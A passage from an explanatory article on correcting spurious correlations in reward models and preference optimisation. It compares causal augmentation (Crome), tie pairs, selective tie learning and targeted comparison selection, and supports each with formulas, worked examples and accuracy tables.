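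On RewardBench, Crome improved average accuracy by up to 5.4%, although the paper's introduction gives 4.5% in one place. The largest gains were 13.2% in the safety category and 7.2% in reasoning. Crome was also better than other reward models at picking the best of several answers, including answers to mathematics problems and harmful requests.

Developers don't need a list of spurious features for this, which is an advantage over methods that penalise named features. But the language model must identify the right causes. If it lists politeness as a cause and users don't care about politeness, the new pairs will add a spurious preference for it. If it leaves out something that users want, the ties may weaken the reward for it.

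Personal preferences are especially at risk of being treated as spurious. Someone who likes short answers would probably also prefer the shorter of two irrelevant ones, yet Crome labels that pair as a tie. The method therefore suits qualities that nearly everyone wants. To write useful pairs for a single user, the language model would first need to know that person's tastes.

### Ties that isolate a spurious feature

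A more direct kind of altered pair changes only the spurious feature. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) calls two items a tie if people value them equally, such as a large red box and a large blue one. Developers choose which item to label "preferred" by coin toss, so they can mix ties with ordinary comparisons without changing the training procedure.

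In the red-box data, ties solve the problem completely. The original comparisons depend only on the sum $w_{\text{size}}+w_{\text{red}}$, which training increases. The ties depend only on $w_{\text{red}}$, and since their labels are random, their loss is lowest when $w_{\text{red}}=0$. Because $w_{\text{size}}$ alone can produce any value of the sum, the best fit sets $w_{\text{red}}$ to zero. Even a small share of ties works if training runs long enough.

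When the camera measures size only roughly, redness carries real information about the label. Training then has to balance the ties against the other comparisons, and the weight on redness shrinks without disappearing. Moya and colleagues derive a bound for this under simplifying assumptions. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary comparisons in the training data, $\lambda_0$ the size of the differences in the spurious feature within those comparisons (the average squared difference), and $\sigma^2$ the same quantity for the ties. Then

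$$\frac{\text{spurious weight with ties}}{\text{spurious weight without ties}}\le\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}.$$

If half of the pairs are ties and redness differs as much in ties as in the other pairs, the weight falls by at least half. If $\sigma^2$ is five times $\lambda_0$, the weight falls to a sixth or less.

The theory is about direct preference optimisation (DPO), which, like FSPO, gets its reward from a language model's own probabilities. For a linear model, DPO amounts to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to differences in features. A spurious feature can gain weight because preferred items have more of it on average, or because it correlates with a causal feature. More comparisons from the same source do not remove this weight, as with the rough camera in the earlier example. The theorem allows for an exception only through the word "generically". If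 the model can observe everything that determines the labels, and the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, the two effects cancel and enough data bring the weight to zero, as with the perfect camera.

Moya and colleagues tested ties on a language model that had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as building age and lobby size merely correlated with quality in training.

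| Training | Correlation holds | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

In a separate test with a small neural network, ties raised accuracy from about 25% to 70% when the correlation was reversed. But they made little visible difference when the training set was small, because random error was the main problem. Ties could therefore be less useful for a new task with only a few comparisons.

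Someone also has to judge that two items are equally good. The discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, an online post about this work, considers a developer who can't measure quality directly but has a careful, expensive way to estimate it. Pairs that tie on the careful estimate can reduce a model's reliance on signs of quality that are easier to check, such as a confident tone, but they can't correct errors in the estimate.

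### Choosing the most useful ties

Some ties have far more effect than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, show why with the gradient of the loss for a single tie. Let $d$ be the difference in the spurious features and $m$ the gap between the scores that the model currently gives the two items. Averaged over the coin toss, the gradient on the spurious weights is

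$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d,$$

where $\beta$ is the scale of the reward. Take $\beta=1$ and a pair of large boxes that differ by one unit of redness. If redness has a weight of 0.8, the gradient is 0.19. If the weight is only 0.1, the gradient is 0.025, and at a weight of zero the tie has no effect. When there are several spurious features, a tie can even increase overall reliance on them, because training adjusts the other weights in response.

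This suggests a low-compute rule of scoring every available tie and training on those with the largest gaps. *Selective Tie Learning* proves that the rule gives the largest expected reduction in spurious reliance among rules that use only these gaps. The proof assumes a linear model, a small total weight on the ties, and normally distributed spurious differences. In a linear simulation, 100 ties chosen this way did as well as about 300 chosen at random.

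The researchers then trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 5,000 comparisons, with up to 2,000 ties available. In one task, a version of the hotel problem, a hotel's value included a random element missing from its description. The spurious features usually reflected the total value, so they gave the model information it could not get from price or distance. In the other task, safe answers were always better than unsafe ones, and in training the safe answers also tended to contain more copies of an emoji. The table shows accuracy with the correlation reversed.

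| Task | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |

Without ties, the hotel model scored 30.5%. Accuracy also rose when the spurious features were unrelated to quality, so the ties had not simply taught the model to prefer worse-looking hotels. On the emoji task, accuracy with the original correlation fell slightly, from 96.1% to 92.6%, with all the ties. In a single run on the hotel task, a model with 4 billion parameters showed a similar advantage for selected ties, with 62.6% accuracy against 27.2% for 500 random ones.

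These models were trained on the comparisons and ties together from the start. The researchers also added ties to a model that had already learned the shortcut, which is closer to adapting a meta-trained reward model. Compared with training from the start, this continued training gave higher accuracy with 100 selected hotel ties (67.3% against 55.9%) but much lower accuracy with all 2,000 (80.2% against 95.3%). The continued model's scores also remained very sensitive to the spurious features. On held-out ties, the average squared gap between scores was 27.4 before any ties were added, 32.8 after continued training and 0.48 after training from the start. Accuracy can therefore improve substantially while the shortcut remains.

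To build ties, the researchers had to know which features were spurious. If a developer only suspects which features are spurious, Moya and colleagues suggest altering several candidates, such as length, style and formatting. If there are no candidates, answers written for other questions could serve as ties, much as in Crome. But *Selective Tie Learning* points out that these answers also differ in content, so training on them can change the weights on causal features. The paper's theory doesn't cover ties of this kind.

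### Comparisons chosen to separate features

Both items in a tie must be equally good, so the developer has to know in advance whether a feature matters. When nobody knows, the obvious course is to ask. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar want developers to control which comparisons people see rather than rely on those that come up in ordinary use. For example, if developers assigned prompts at random, medical experts and lay users would judge the same mix of answers, so differences in expertise would no longer make jargon look better than it is. Where random assignment is impractical, they suggest asking users about their aims or inferring those aims from past conversations.

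Random prompts do not separate two features of the answers themselves, such as completeness and length. For that, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose targeted changes to one feature at a time. They adapt a measure from survey research, which for a feature $k$ that is either present or absent is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(\text{prefer the version with }k\text{ to the version without it}\mid z)\big].$$

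Here $z$ stands for all the other features, which are identical in the two versions, and the average runs over the values of $z$ that the developer cares about. If a feature never affects the choice, the measure is 0.5. A feature that helps summaries and harms stories could also average 0.5, so developers would have to measure its effect in each task separately.

Chen and colleagues' method chooses the pairs expected to reveal most about the reward, and it also places recorded behaviours in a single ranking. If an annotator prefers A to B and B to C, the method can infer a preference for A over C without another question. Placing an eleventh behaviour in a ranking of ten takes at most four questions and shows how it compares with all ten. But a method that selects from recordings can't offer a comparison involving a large blue box if no recording contains one. Someone would first have to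 record new behaviour or alter an existing clip.

Meta-training can make this kind of selection less effective. Many selection rules pick the pair about which the model is most uncertain. Suppose a model has seen one graded comparison between a large red box and a small blue one. If its prior has a variance of 1 on both weights, the variance of its prediction is 2 for a large blue box against a small red one and 0.67 for another pair of the old kind, so the rule would pick the first pair, which separates the features. With the meta-trained prior from the storeroom example, which has a variance of 1 on size and 0.01 on redness, the two variances are 0.52 and 0.50. The rule then barely favors the useful pair, because meta-training has left the model confident about redness. Hejna and Sadigh's rule, which picks pairs on which copies of a meta-trained model disagree, could have the same weakness.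 With a meta-trained model, it may be safer for a person to list the suspect features and choose pairs that separate them.

### What each method costs in a new task

The storeroom example also shows how much more useful some of these pairs are than others. After unlimited comparisons of the old kind, the adapted model had weights of 0.20 on size and 0.80 on redness. The table shows how many further graded comparisons it needs, on average, to rank a large blue box above a small red one.

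| Further pairs | Number needed | Who supplies the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Large red box against small blue box | No number is enough | Annotator |
| Large red box against large blue box (a tie) | 60 | Engineer, who knows that colour is irrelevant |
| Large red box against small red box | 60 | Annotator |
| Large blue box against small red box | 15 | Annotator |

The last kind of pair is the most informative because both features change, in opposite directions. Pairs of this kind require a quarter as many comparisons as pairs that change only one feature. But 60 ties may still cost less than 15 human answers, since a program can recolour the boxes in existing images and no annotator has to look at them.

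Neither number is small for a user who will answer only a handful of questions. If a feature is irrelevant in every task, it is better to add ties during meta-training. The reward model would then start the new task with little or no weight on redness, and could use the new comparisons to learn what does vary between tasks. The engineer would only have to add the ties once for all later tasks.

Ties in meta-training would be a mistake for a feature such as length, which some users care about. The reward model would learn to ignore length and would have trouble taking it into account again for a user who wants short answers. Information about length preferences has to come from the new user. Five pairs of answers that differ only in length would already be useful, because a user with no preference would have only about a 3% chance of picking the shorter answer all five times.

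A reason could work even faster. A user who writes "too long" after one comparison has named the feature and its direction, and users could also name features that the developer never thought to vary. To use such remarks, the reward model would have to learn from earlier users how they relate to later choices. ReCouPLe learns something similar across robot tasks, but Hwang and colleagues gave it no comparisons or reasons from the new task, so they did not measure how much one reason from that task would help.
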